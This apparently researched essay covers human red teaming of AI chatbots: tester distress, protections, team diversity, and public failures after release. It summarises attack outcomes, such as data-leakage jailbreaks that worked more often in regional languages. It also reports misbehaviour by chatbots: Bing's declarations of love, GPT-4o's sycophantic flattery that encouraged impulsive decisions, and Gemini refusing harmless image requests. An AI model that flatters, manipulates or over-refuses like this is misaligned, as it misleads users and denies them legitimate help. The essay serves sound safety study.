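Red teamers partly write the harmful material they assess, while content moderators judge whether posts that strangers have already written break the rules. To test whether a chatbot would help write a cruel post about a schoolgirl, for example, a red teamer has to decide who the girl is and what would hurt her, then ask for help in the voice of a classmate who hates her. If the model refuses, the red teamer stays in character and tries again.

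Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that taking part can do harm that watching does not. They cite studies of US veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after researchers accounted for each veteran's exposure to violence. Red teaming differs from war because red teamers hurt nobody and know they are talking to software. A much closer comparison, which the paper also describes, is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a woman they knew was a computer character. They showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the woman communicated only by text. Stress during an experiment is, however, very different from lasting injury.

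The paper compares parts of the job with four other professions. Red teamers play villains, as actors do, and some actors who played patients for medical trainees developed their characters' symptoms. Theatres use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and debriefing, in which actors discuss how a part felt. Therapists also have to think constantly about harm to others, which can wear down their sympathy, and a varied caseload seems to help. War photographers document terrible things, and some treat disturbing pictures like radiation, keeping track of their dose. Content moderators see similar material day after day. In one study of moderators, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used counselling services were not. (The most distressed people may also be the likeliest to seek counselling, which would hide any benefit.)

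Pendse and colleagues recommend adapting these practices for red teamers, but did not test any of them.

### What researchers have measured in red teamers

The best measurements of how red teaming affects testers come from a small experiment in South Korea. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans stereotype as less able. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that stereotype, and filled in questionnaires before and after. Distress and negative feelings both rose by amounts psychologists class as large. Participants also thought less well of their group afterwards, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

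Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and two felt that their future might not turn out well. The researchers offered contacts for free counselling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress. The experiment had no comparison group that only read the insults, so it cannot show whether inventing them caused worse reactions than reading them would have.

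Evidence from professionals is thinner. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a summer 2023 survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems. Only nine were red teamers, and four of those did no other work. The red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. In interviews, the researchers found that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. One interviewee had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors wrote.

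The researchers call this moral injury, the distress of doing or witnessing something that violates one's morals. When they later presented a list of problems to 14 content workers in workshops, moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to recognise. However, only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester.

Pendse and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that red teamers suffer poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance. But Zhang and colleagues report those symptoms for content workers in general, and on average the people they surveyed rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Anthropic's crowdworkers generally enjoyed attacking its models. So there is good evidence that a session of red teaming can upset people, but the argument that years of it cause PTSD still relies on evidence from moderators and other professions. There is even less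 evidence about the worst material, and Kale and colleagues list the effect of AI-generated child sexual abuse material on red teamers among their open research problems.

### Support at work

In Ren and colleagues' interviews in China, most companies offered testers no formal psychological support. One tester said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Coworkers looked after one another informally or said nothing, and one felt he was adding to the others' suffering.

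By contrast, everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, though only five of the nine red teamers had used it. The researchers recruited partly through technology companies and their contractors, and employers that forward a wellbeing survey probably treat their staff better than most. One interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning contractors' staff.

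The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues argue that an event was not necessarily safe just because nobody consulted its therapists. People may stay away because of stigma, a performance target or fear for their jobs.

The best-known case of harm in this kind of work involved data labellers. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that OpenAI had hired Sama, a data firm with staff in Kenya, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for its models. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and the four Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. They were entitled to see counsellors but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful.

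Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It had also begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. Sama said the instructions to collect illegal categories arrived after the project began. OpenAI said it had never wanted those categories and blamed a miscommunication. The early end is therefore poor evidence that distress alone drives contractors away, but it does show that a company can abruptly lose the people who handle its worst material.

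### Opting out of topics

If testers are allowed to refuse a subject, that subject will probably get fewer probes. Suppose ten testers each write ten probes about self-harm, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 2 per cent of such probes. They have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If seven of them opt out, the chance falls to 45 per cent for the remaining three.

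The manager could ask those three to write all hundred probes. This would restore the number of probes, but it would more than triple the three testers' exposure, and the probes would draw on three people's ideas instead of ten. At the Chinese e-commerce company described earlier, pornography testing passed to the women on the team in a similar way. Hiring more people willing to cover the subject would avoid this but cost more.

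Screening can have the same effect before testing starts. Kim and colleagues gave applicants a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma and turned away seven who showed signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness. This was clearly right, but if discrimination had caused any of those symptoms, the study may have lost people who could have imitated it especially accurately.

Banning opt-outs would not necessarily improve testing. A tester who can't bear a subject can write ten weak probes about it, and the log will show ten probes and no failures. If an opt-out is recorded, the manager at least knows that the subject needs another tester. Coverage suffers most when testers informally choose the subjects they can tolerate and nobody tracks the ones left untested.

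### Time limits and rotation

Short sessions mainly rule out long conversations. In the 45 minutes that Kim and colleagues allowed, participants made about four attacks each, averaging seven exchanges per attack, and the longest attack had 26. At that pace, a conversation of 60 exchanges would take about 100 minutes, so participants would have missed any failure that appears only near its end.

Fourteen of the 20 participants said the 45-minute session was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many had struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success, so the session ended just as they were getting good at it. One participant asked to stop ten minutes early. The time limit was part of the experiment's design and not purely a safety measure, but the participants' responses are still the most direct evidence that a time limit keeps testers from sending probes they would willingly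 have sent.

A tester with a daily limit can still hold a long conversation if the software saves it, for example by spreading 60 exchanges over three days. But the tester then has to resume playing the same hateful character each day, even though de-roling is meant to help testers leave the character behind. A second tester could take over, but might write differently enough to change how the model responds.

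The red teamers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues typically spent an hour and a half at a stretch on harmful content, so a two-hour cap wouldn't change the typical tester's day, but a half-hour cap would.

Under rotation, testers move between subjects or take turns on the worst ones. This reduces their expertise more than their testing time. The interviewee who studied white supremacist blogs was learning how people hide their meaning from outsiders, and a tester who moves on after a fortnight may never learn this. Testers who rotate are therefore likely to try the obvious probes in a subject but miss the subtle ones. But newcomers may try things the previous tester had stopped considering. Pendse and colleagues favour a variety of projects because repetitive work can make people feel they achieve nothing. Rotation also exposes more people to the material, each for less time, and nobody has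 shown whether this reduces the total harm to a team.

### Blurred and greyscale images

Blurring is the one protection whose effect on accuracy researchers have measured well, though in people judging existing images. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease asked online workers to sort images as sexual, violent or safe. When workers could not remove the blur, a medium blur lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and a strong one by 26.9. When they could click or hover to reveal part of a strongly blurred image, their accuracy stayed within two points of that for unblurred images.

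The benefit to the viewer is less certain. Das and colleagues reported that adjustable blur reduced the emotional impact of the task. They described an earlier trial with Google's moderators, who felt better when they saw pictures in greyscale but found blurring irritating. Other experiments have found no benefit from either, possibly because people imagine what they cannot see.

In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) tested image filters with 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. Only seven could tell what a fully blurred photograph showed. When an AI filter turned a photograph into a pencil-style drawing, 104 could describe it, and their negative feelings were 30 per cent weaker than when they saw the original. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this part of the study used a different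 photograph for each filter, and some photographs are easier to make out than others.

Red teamers can still use the same prompts when images are blurred, but they may miss the model's failures. A tester who asked for a bloody street scene can probably tell through the blur whether the model drew one. She is more likely to miss something she didn't ask for, such as the woman in her underwear whom Microsoft's image generator added to a picture of a car accident. Adjustable blur helps only if she suspects the image contains something she should check. Greyscale would hide less, but a tester could still mistake blood for spilt water. Kale and colleagues say features such as blurring still need studies with companies and the firms that supply red teamers.

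### Debriefing and handing work over

Debriefing reduces coverage relatively little. If a tester spends 15 minutes of a two-hour session discussing how it felt to play a bully, she loses an eighth of her testing time but can still test any subject. Her colleagues may even get ideas for new probes from the conversation. However, testers could avoid a subject if they had to explain an embarrassing role to their manager. Pendse and colleagues suggest meeting in a space separate from the company, and using a different computer profile for red teaming to keep the character apart from the tester's ordinary work.

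Some testers use prepared prompts so that they don't have to invent harmful ones themselves. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." The tester still has to read the answers, but may feel less responsible for them. This approach leaves out prompts that aren't on the list and improvised follow-ups to interesting replies. A team could keep some of these tests by having some people write prompts and others judge the answers.

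Software can take over both jobs, but it has limits and could make the work worse for the people who remain. Pendse and colleagues expect automation to handle the familiar cases and leave humans with stranger and more disturbing ones. A tester who used to spend a fifth of their time on extreme material might then spend all of it that way, even if the team as a whole sees less. Gillespie and colleagues worry that a company that regards the job as automated will spend less on protecting the people still doing it.

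### Do protected testers find less?

Suppose a company cuts the time its testers spend on violent material from five hours a day to three. They would have to find two-thirds more failures per hour to find as many as before, and the extra rest probably wouldn't raise their rate that much. The testers can spend the other two hours on milder subjects, so the company would lose some coverage of violent material but cover those subjects more thoroughly. It could also train more people to share the work of testing violent material.

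One argument against a trade-off between protection and coverage is that unprotected testers also miss things. An interviewee who sometimes spent nearly a full day on toxic reports told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud one's judgement. In the Korean experiment, one participant began accepting the chatbot's discriminatory answers instead of contesting them. This numbness could be worse for coverage than a missing probe, because the tester sends the right message, gets a harmful answer and marks it as harmless.

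Pendse and colleagues argue that healthier testers would find more vulnerabilities, citing research that links persistent, uncontrollable stress to lower creativity. They present this as a question for future research. Testing can also suffer when experienced testers leave, because their replacements have to learn the job. Ren and colleagues report that male testers who expressed discomfort with pornography either moved to other work or left.

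Both sides could be right, one about the short term and the other about the long term. A time limit clearly stops some probes today, as the disappointed participants in Korea show. Any benefit from healthier testers would appear over months, as they judged more steadily and resigned less often, but nobody has followed red teamers for that long while counting what they found. Employers have a duty not to injure their staff even if injured staff find more bugs, so the case for protection doesn't depend on what such a study would find. The results would still help employers decide which protections to choose and how many testers to hire.

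A trial could settle much of this. For three months, a company could randomly assign how long testers spend on harmful material, two or four hours a day, and whether they choose their subjects or are given them. No ethics board should accept a group with no protection, but comparing reasonable arrangements would be enough. All the testers would work on the same model, in which engineers had planted known failures. The researchers could then count how many of these failures each group found and how many it saw but marked as harmless. They would also record distress, resignations and the number of probes on each subject.

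Large companies may already have logs that could partly answer this question. Timestamps would show whether testers find fewer failures in their fourth hour than in their first, and a second reviewer could check whether they misjudge more answers in the weeks before they resign. Linking those records to testers' health would be more sensitive. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring wellbeing can become workplace surveillance, and that it increases an employer's legal liability if the findings are severe.

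## Who the testers are and what they fail to notice

Even a red teamer with plenty of time, legal protection and no embarrassment will send only the probes that occur to her. Suppose a blind customer asks the furniture shop's chatbot how to assemble a wardrobe, and it tells him to match each part to the drawing on page 3. A sighted team could easily miss this failure because it might not occur to anyone on the team to write as a blind customer.

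The makeup of a team also affects how it judges answers. Suppose someone does send the probe, and the chatbot suggests that the customer ask a relative to build the wardrobe for him. A sighted reviewer may find this kind and sensible. A blind reviewer who assembles his own furniture may mark it as a failure, because the customer asked for instructions and got none.

An auditor can find tests that the red teamers never ran by comparing the test log with customers' messages, but if no tester recognised an answer as harmful, the log shows it as a pass.

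### Who the testers have been

Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study at Anthropic is unusual in recording who its crowdworkers were. All 324 lived in the United States, and 115 answered a survey about themselves. Of those, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. About two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share. None was aged 18 to 24, and 92 per cent reported no disability. A few workers wrote most of the attacks and may not have answered the survey, so it is only a rough guide to who wrote them. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so the researchers could not check whether people's backgrounds affected what they tried.

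The experts who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 were a narrow group. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had chosen people with advanced education or industry experience. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they probed the model and interpreted the risks. It also thought its recruiting favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms.

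A tester's background can affect what they think to test. The Financial Times (2023) reported that one of those testers, Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi for bias about gender, race and religion, including attitudes to head coverings. A chemist on the same team might never have thought to ask about head coverings. Pakzad found that the model was prone to stereotyping marginalised communities, according to Information Age's *Capability testing of GPT-4 revealed, as EU regulatory pressure persists*.

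OpenAI recruited more widely the following year. Its *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. That is a clear improvement, although many of the languages probably had only one or two speakers on the team. These figures also leave out age and disability. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper published that November, includes age among the characteristics a company should consider when choosing a team, along with profession, education, gender, location and language.

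Outsiders still can't always find out basic facts about the people who do this work. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no credit for disclosing where its data workers live, how it pays them or what protections they have. Data workers are a larger group than red teamers, so this is only indirect evidence about who tests the models.

Academic red teamers come from a narrow range of occupations. All 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had a background in computer science. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of prompts, and tended to measure success by how often attacks worked and how much of that space they covered. The other two came from language processing and treated red teaming as detecting inappropriate text. A nurse or a teacher would more likely start by thinking about who could get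 hurt.

### Ten testers who think alike

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether testers resemble one another. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot always gives blind customers the same useless answer. Ten testers each know a little about blindness. Each has a 50 per cent chance of asking a question that triggers the answer and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance of recognising it as a failure. Each tester therefore has a 30 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.6) of noticing the problem.

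If the ten are independent, the formula for repeated tests gives the chance that at least one of them notices:

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If all ten testers think exactly alike, they all miss whatever one misses, and the team's chance of finding the flaw stays at 30 per cent, the same as for a single tester. Most real teams fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Five pairs of like-minded testers would have an 83 per cent chance, and two like-minded groups of five would have 51 per cent.

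A varied group of testers helps much less if one person judges all the answers they get from the model. With ten independent testers, somebody will almost certainly send the probe that exposes a failure, but if the only reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it, the team's chance of catching it is also about 60 per cent. An eleventh tester would hardly change that, while a second, equally reliable and independent reviewer would raise it to 84 per cent.

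One person who knows a subject well can also be better than ten who know a little. If a blind tester has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the failure, the team has at least that chance, even if the other nine testers have no chance of noticing it. If the team instead had ten independent testers with a 9 per cent chance each, its chance would be 61 per cent.

### STAR

Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind have tried to manage both what testers attempt and who judges the results. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 people in the United States, 225 of whom held 8,360 conversations in English with a company's chatbot in January 2024.

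Software first writes each tester's instructions by filling in a template. The instructions name a rule that the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to try, and a purpose for the conversation, such as looking up information. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the software adds a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The tester chooses the topic. Because the software picks the combinations at random, testers can't all focus on the harms they know best.

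Two other people then judge the conversation. If the tester was trying to make the chatbot insult Black women, both judges are Black women. Medical professionals judge medical answers, and fact-checkers judge answers about public affairs. Each judge rates the conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explains the rating in writing.

If the two ratings differ by at least two points, a third person with the same background or expertise reads the conversation and both explanations, then adds a rating. The researchers keep all three ratings because a majority vote could discard a well-founded minority view.

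Weidinger and colleagues also gave some conversations to outsiders, to test whether it mattered that judges belonged to the targeted group. Members of the group thought the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of conversations, and outsiders thought so in 41 per cent. For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's combined figure for outsiders is less reliable, because it is 30 per cent in the text and 38 or 39 in the tables, all of which are hard to reconcile with about 41 per cent on each rule. Only 17 per cent of the conversations went to both kinds of judge, so differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap.

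Judges from the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders objected more often when the chatbot let a user's bigoted remark pass unchallenged, and they were more willing to excuse an answer that included a disclaimer. A company would miss some harms if it used only outsiders, and might miss others if it used only members of the group.

Testers who belonged to the group being targeted were no better at attacking the chatbot than other testers. Members made half of the attacks on each group and got the chatbot to break the assigned rule 26 per cent of the time. Other testers succeeded 29 per cent of the time, a difference that could again be due to chance. This does not show whether background affects what people think to test, because the instructions told every tester which group and which harm to target.

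Assigning the targets revealed a failure that a less systematic team might have missed. The chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than you would expect from its results for race and gender separately. But the researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted, so they have less evidence about those groups.

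### Bias and language in Asia

The Singapore-led challenge of late 2024 let testers help choose what to look for. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), published by IMDA, the regulator that organised the challenge, describes an in-person event for 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Another 308 people took part online a month later. Before the in-person event, the experts discussed nine categories of bias based on an American benchmark and voted on which mattered most in their own countries.

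India's team added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Vietnam's team chose age, which was already listed, but explained that prejudice in Vietnam is often against the young. A tester who knew only the American version of the category would probably have tested the models for prejudice against old people instead.

Recognising a harm can depend on local knowledge. In one example from Singapore, a tester asked a model to write a conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to choose their names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. Readers who don't recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names will see nothing wrong. The tester flagged the answer because it matched each vice to an ethnic group in line with local stereotypes.

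At the in-person event, testers flagged 2,209 answers as biased. Annotators agreed that 67 per cent of the flagged answers in regional languages were biased, and 49 per cent of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That is plausible, but the percentages are of flagged answers, not of all the answers testers received. Also, staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for its regional language. Some of the gap may therefore be the effect *STAR* measured, with local judges recognising more of the harm.

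Local judges can raise false alarms too. One flagged answer suggested cities in Bihar, an Indian state, to a Bihari man looking for a partner. IMDA thought it might be unfair to penalise the model, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

A second challenge, in January 2026, tested whether simulated apps would reveal data they were supposed to protect. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 testers from 14 countries, who attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. Attacks that exploited how a model breaks text into pieces succeeded 53 per cent of the time in regional languages and 22 per cent in English. Attacks that relied on social norms or authority succeeded less often in regional languages, at 26 per cent compared with 38 per cent in English. A team therefore can't predict how a product will behave in Khmer by assuming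 it will do somewhat worse than in English.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract data from an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. If the participant did the English version first, practice may have helped, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

Similar problems occur in major languages. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop at which chatbots kept appropriate boundaries in English but gave unsolicited, explicit advice about infidelity when participants switched to Spanish.

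Testers who translate English prompts will find some of these failures, but not those that depend on culture. A researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* pointed out that "that's a good question" is a natural chatbot reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. Testers using translated prompts could miss a caste insult for the same reason.

### Testing on behalf of children

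Companies can't ordinarily hire children to get a chatbot to talk about suicide or sex, so adult testers pretend to be children. Weedon and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly three in four teenagers reported using chatbots as companions. Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers.

At one workshop, adults played the role of a student using a history chatbot. One participant slipped in the false claim that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the chatbot repeated it in later answers. The participant knew the claim was false, but a student who had heard it from a classmate might have taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

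The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran a larger test, published as *Fake Friend* in August 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then ran 60 prompts repeatedly and rated just over half of the 1,200 answers as harmful. The test shows that adults can find serious failures this way. Its figure doesn't estimate how often children get harmful answers, because the group campaigns for tighter regulation and chose prompts likely to produce them.

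Adult testers are likely to miss failures that they could find only by thinking like a child. A tester may ask directly about extreme diets, while a real 13-year-old might begin by asking why nobody sat with her at lunch. The tester may also misjudge the reply, for example by dismissing something as an obvious joke when a child would believe it. And if a chatbot estimates users' ages from how they write, it may classify the tester as an adult and never apply its protections for children.

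Young people can do some testing themselves when the subject is mild. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (2024), Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues ran a two-week workshop in which 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 built small machine-learning apps and looked for flaws in one another's. By the end, all of them could identify biases in such software. The apps were much simpler than a chatbot, and nobody compared the teenagers with adult testers, so it is unclear how many failures they would find that adults miss.

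A company could also ask teenagers, with their parents' consent, to describe what they and their friends ask chatbots. Adults could then send the more worrying versions, so the teenagers wouldn't be exposed to anything dangerous. Hiring 18- and 19-year-olds would be simpler still, since they are adults who remember being 15 better than a 45-year-old tester does. About 14 per cent of participants in *STAR* were aged 18 to 24, compared with none of the respondents to Anthropic's survey.

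### Objections to recruiting by identity

Identity can be a poor guide to what someone knows. An upper-caste professor could represent India on a red team and know less about caste insults than the people they are aimed at. The Singapore challenge recruited by country, but the University of Tokyo (2024) reported that Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research institute and two AI organisations. These participants may have shared more assumptions with AI researchers elsewhere than with shop assistants in Japan. IMDA accepts that such small groups may not fully represent their countries.

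Companies could deal with this by asking recruits what they know, for instance whether they use a screen reader every day. Until companies have a better way to find people who will recognise a harm, they should also consider which groups recruits belong to. Group membership made no clear difference to how well people attacked the chatbot in *STAR*, but it predicted a nine-point difference in how they judged hate speech.

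Another objection, for which there is fairly good evidence, is that diverse testers will find much the same things if they all follow the same instructions. Fewer than half of the people in *STAR* reported having no disability, so the group included many who could have tested how the chatbot treated disabled users, but the instructions assigned targets only by race and gender.

Weidinger and colleagues also used software to group nearly 15,000 conversations by subject, including some that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30 per cent of the flagged conversations but only about 1 per cent in *STAR*, and even less in the data from Anthropic's crowdworkers and from DEF CON. Some users may just have been complaining about poor advice, which a safety team could reasonably leave to others. Still, recruiting a more varied group did not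 by itself bring the tests closer to what was bothering users.

The two Singapore challenges differed in the same way. In 2024, participants could add caste to the list of harms before testing began. In 2026, people from 14 countries all attempted the same seven data-leakage tasks, so they could reveal differences between languages but had little chance to raise other kinds of harm. Ahmad and colleagues write that a company's own staff generally decide first which areas to test, although outside experts can later broaden them. A company that wants to benefit from a varied team should therefore involve it before writing the harm taxonomy. *STAR*'s software could easily use caste in place of race, as its designers point out, but someone must first recognize that caste is relevant.

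Asking people to relive their own mistreatment is also hard on them, as the South Korean experiment with stereotyped students showed. *STAR* included rest breaks and let people opt out, but because of the matching, many still spent their time reading abuse aimed at people like them.

The *STAR* results suggest a way to reduce this burden. Members of a group were no better than others at provoking the chatbot, so a company could have other people write the attacks and ask members only to judge the answers. Members would still have to read the insults, but not invent them. Judging would still be a lot of work, since it took 1,622 hours in *STAR*, slightly more than the attacks did.

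People who do this testing may also want more influence than the job usually gives them. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in red teaming is "an object being secured, or a resource being used", and note that public events let people test only systems that companies have already built. A blind tester might conclude that the shop shouldn't offer assembly advice through a chatbot at all, but once the chatbot is built, the shop will probably only want to know which answers to fix.

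## Failures the public found after release

Companies keep most of their test plans and logs private, so outsiders usually learn what a red team missed only when users run into it. Six cases between 2023 and 2026 are documented well enough to consider whether the failure was excluded from testing, was missed by chance because it was rare, was known before launch, or arose from a later change to the product. No company has published a full test log for any of the six, so we can only judge which explanation is most likely.

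### Bing's long conversations, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. Within days, some were posting alarming exchanges. In the best-known exchange, the chatbot called itself Sydney, told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and insisted that he was not happily married.

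Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI red teamed GPT-4 from late summer 2022, without any added safeguards, to see what harmful answers testers could produce. A team from several disciplines then ran numerous rounds of red teaming on Bing itself, which helped Microsoft understand how "adversarial actors" might exploit it. Other testers looked for shortcomings that ordinary users might encounter, without posing as attackers. By April 2023, Microsoft was also measuring jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), harmful content and claims that the search results didn't support. None of these categories clearly covers a chatbot declaring its love for a married man.

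A week into the trial, Microsoft gave its first explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*. It told users that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. It also said it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns.

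Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). That is hard to accept, because a tester can ask 15 questions in under an hour. The most likely explanation is that testers left out long conversations because they thought of the product as a search engine and saw little reason to keep talking once it had answered. Embarrassment may also have contributed, but nothing in Microsoft's account suggests it.

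Microsoft also told users that most of them would never see the problem. It was probably rare across all conversations but much more common in long personal ones, and a few dozen tests using long personal conversations would have had a good chance of finding it.

The best rival explanation is that the failure was already known before release. On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and called him "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was authentic. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* treats the November chatbot as Bing Chat itself and mentions complaints about its behaviour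 after long conversations.

If the complaint was genuine, Microsoft had a description of the failure more than two months before launch, but it may not have reached anyone who could use it. According to Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who spotted the post, the Microsoft representative who handled it had "no idea what's going on". A year later, Shane Jones also had trouble getting his reports about the company's image generator to the right people.

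### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google began letting its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024 and withdrew the feature about three weeks later. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that users who asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope had received pictures of women and people of colour, and that Gemini sometimes declined to depict white people. In an NPR report carried by LAist, one user describes asking for an Australian and getting three Asian people and a Black person.

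Gemini's image errors came from a correction for an older problem. Image generators trained on the internet draw too many male doctors and white executives, and according to LAist, Google added hidden text to every image request to counter this. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid past mistakes, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted a request for football players to produce a range of people, but it had not allowed for requests where a range would clearly be wrong.

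If the hidden text accompanied every request, this failure can't have been rare, and a tester who asked for a few Vikings would probably have seen it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed it "mostly" on a lack of thorough testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. SiliconANGLE (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that Google held several internal reviews before launch but did not test all the ways the feature might fail. Nobody can test them all, so the fairer criticism is that historical figures are an obvious thing to ask an image generator for.

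It seems most likely that testers left out the prompts that would have exposed the failure. Reviewers checking for too little variety had no particular reason to request a picture in which variety would be a mistake. A workplace norm could have made this worse, because an employee might have hesitated to report that a product drew too few white people when colleagues had worked hard to make it draw more people of other races.

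That is only an inference, but in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article based on interviews with employees, Solana reports that Google knew before launch that its approach to diversity was harming the model's performance. That would make this a known failure. The article is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes, and outsiders have no test records to check it against. Albergotti thinks nobody at Google set out to produce such pictures and blames technical errors made in a hurry.

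Part of the failure may also have developed after the launch. Raghavan wrote that "over time" the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests, but he didn't say whether this happened before or after the launch. If it happened afterwards, testing before release would not have revealed it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

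OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing of the update in unusual detail. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In-house experts talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. A small number of real users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version. OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a red team may never have seen this update.

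None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The automated scores were good and users in A/B tests liked the update, so OpenAI launched it.

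The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because people tend to like it. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflect the same preference, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse. The newsletter Interconnects expresses sympathy for the people who had to decide, noting that odd models are common, that it can be very hard to identify what is off about one, and that relying on personal impressions feels risky.

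OpenAI's sycophancy failure was partly known before release. Testers had noticed a symptom, though nobody had yet called it sycophancy, and the company launched despite their doubts. Experts who talked to the model at length must have received some flattering answers, but they had no way to measure what they saw. No law or rule of decency prevented OpenAI from building a test, so the lack of one doesn't show that the problem was off limits to testers. A tester could have presented the model with a terrible business plan and counted how often it approved.

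A later change may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI and wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If the tested version lacked that message, users received a slightly different version from the one testers had approved. By then OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o since its release in May 2024, so the hundred or so outsiders who red teamed the original had examined a noticeably different model.

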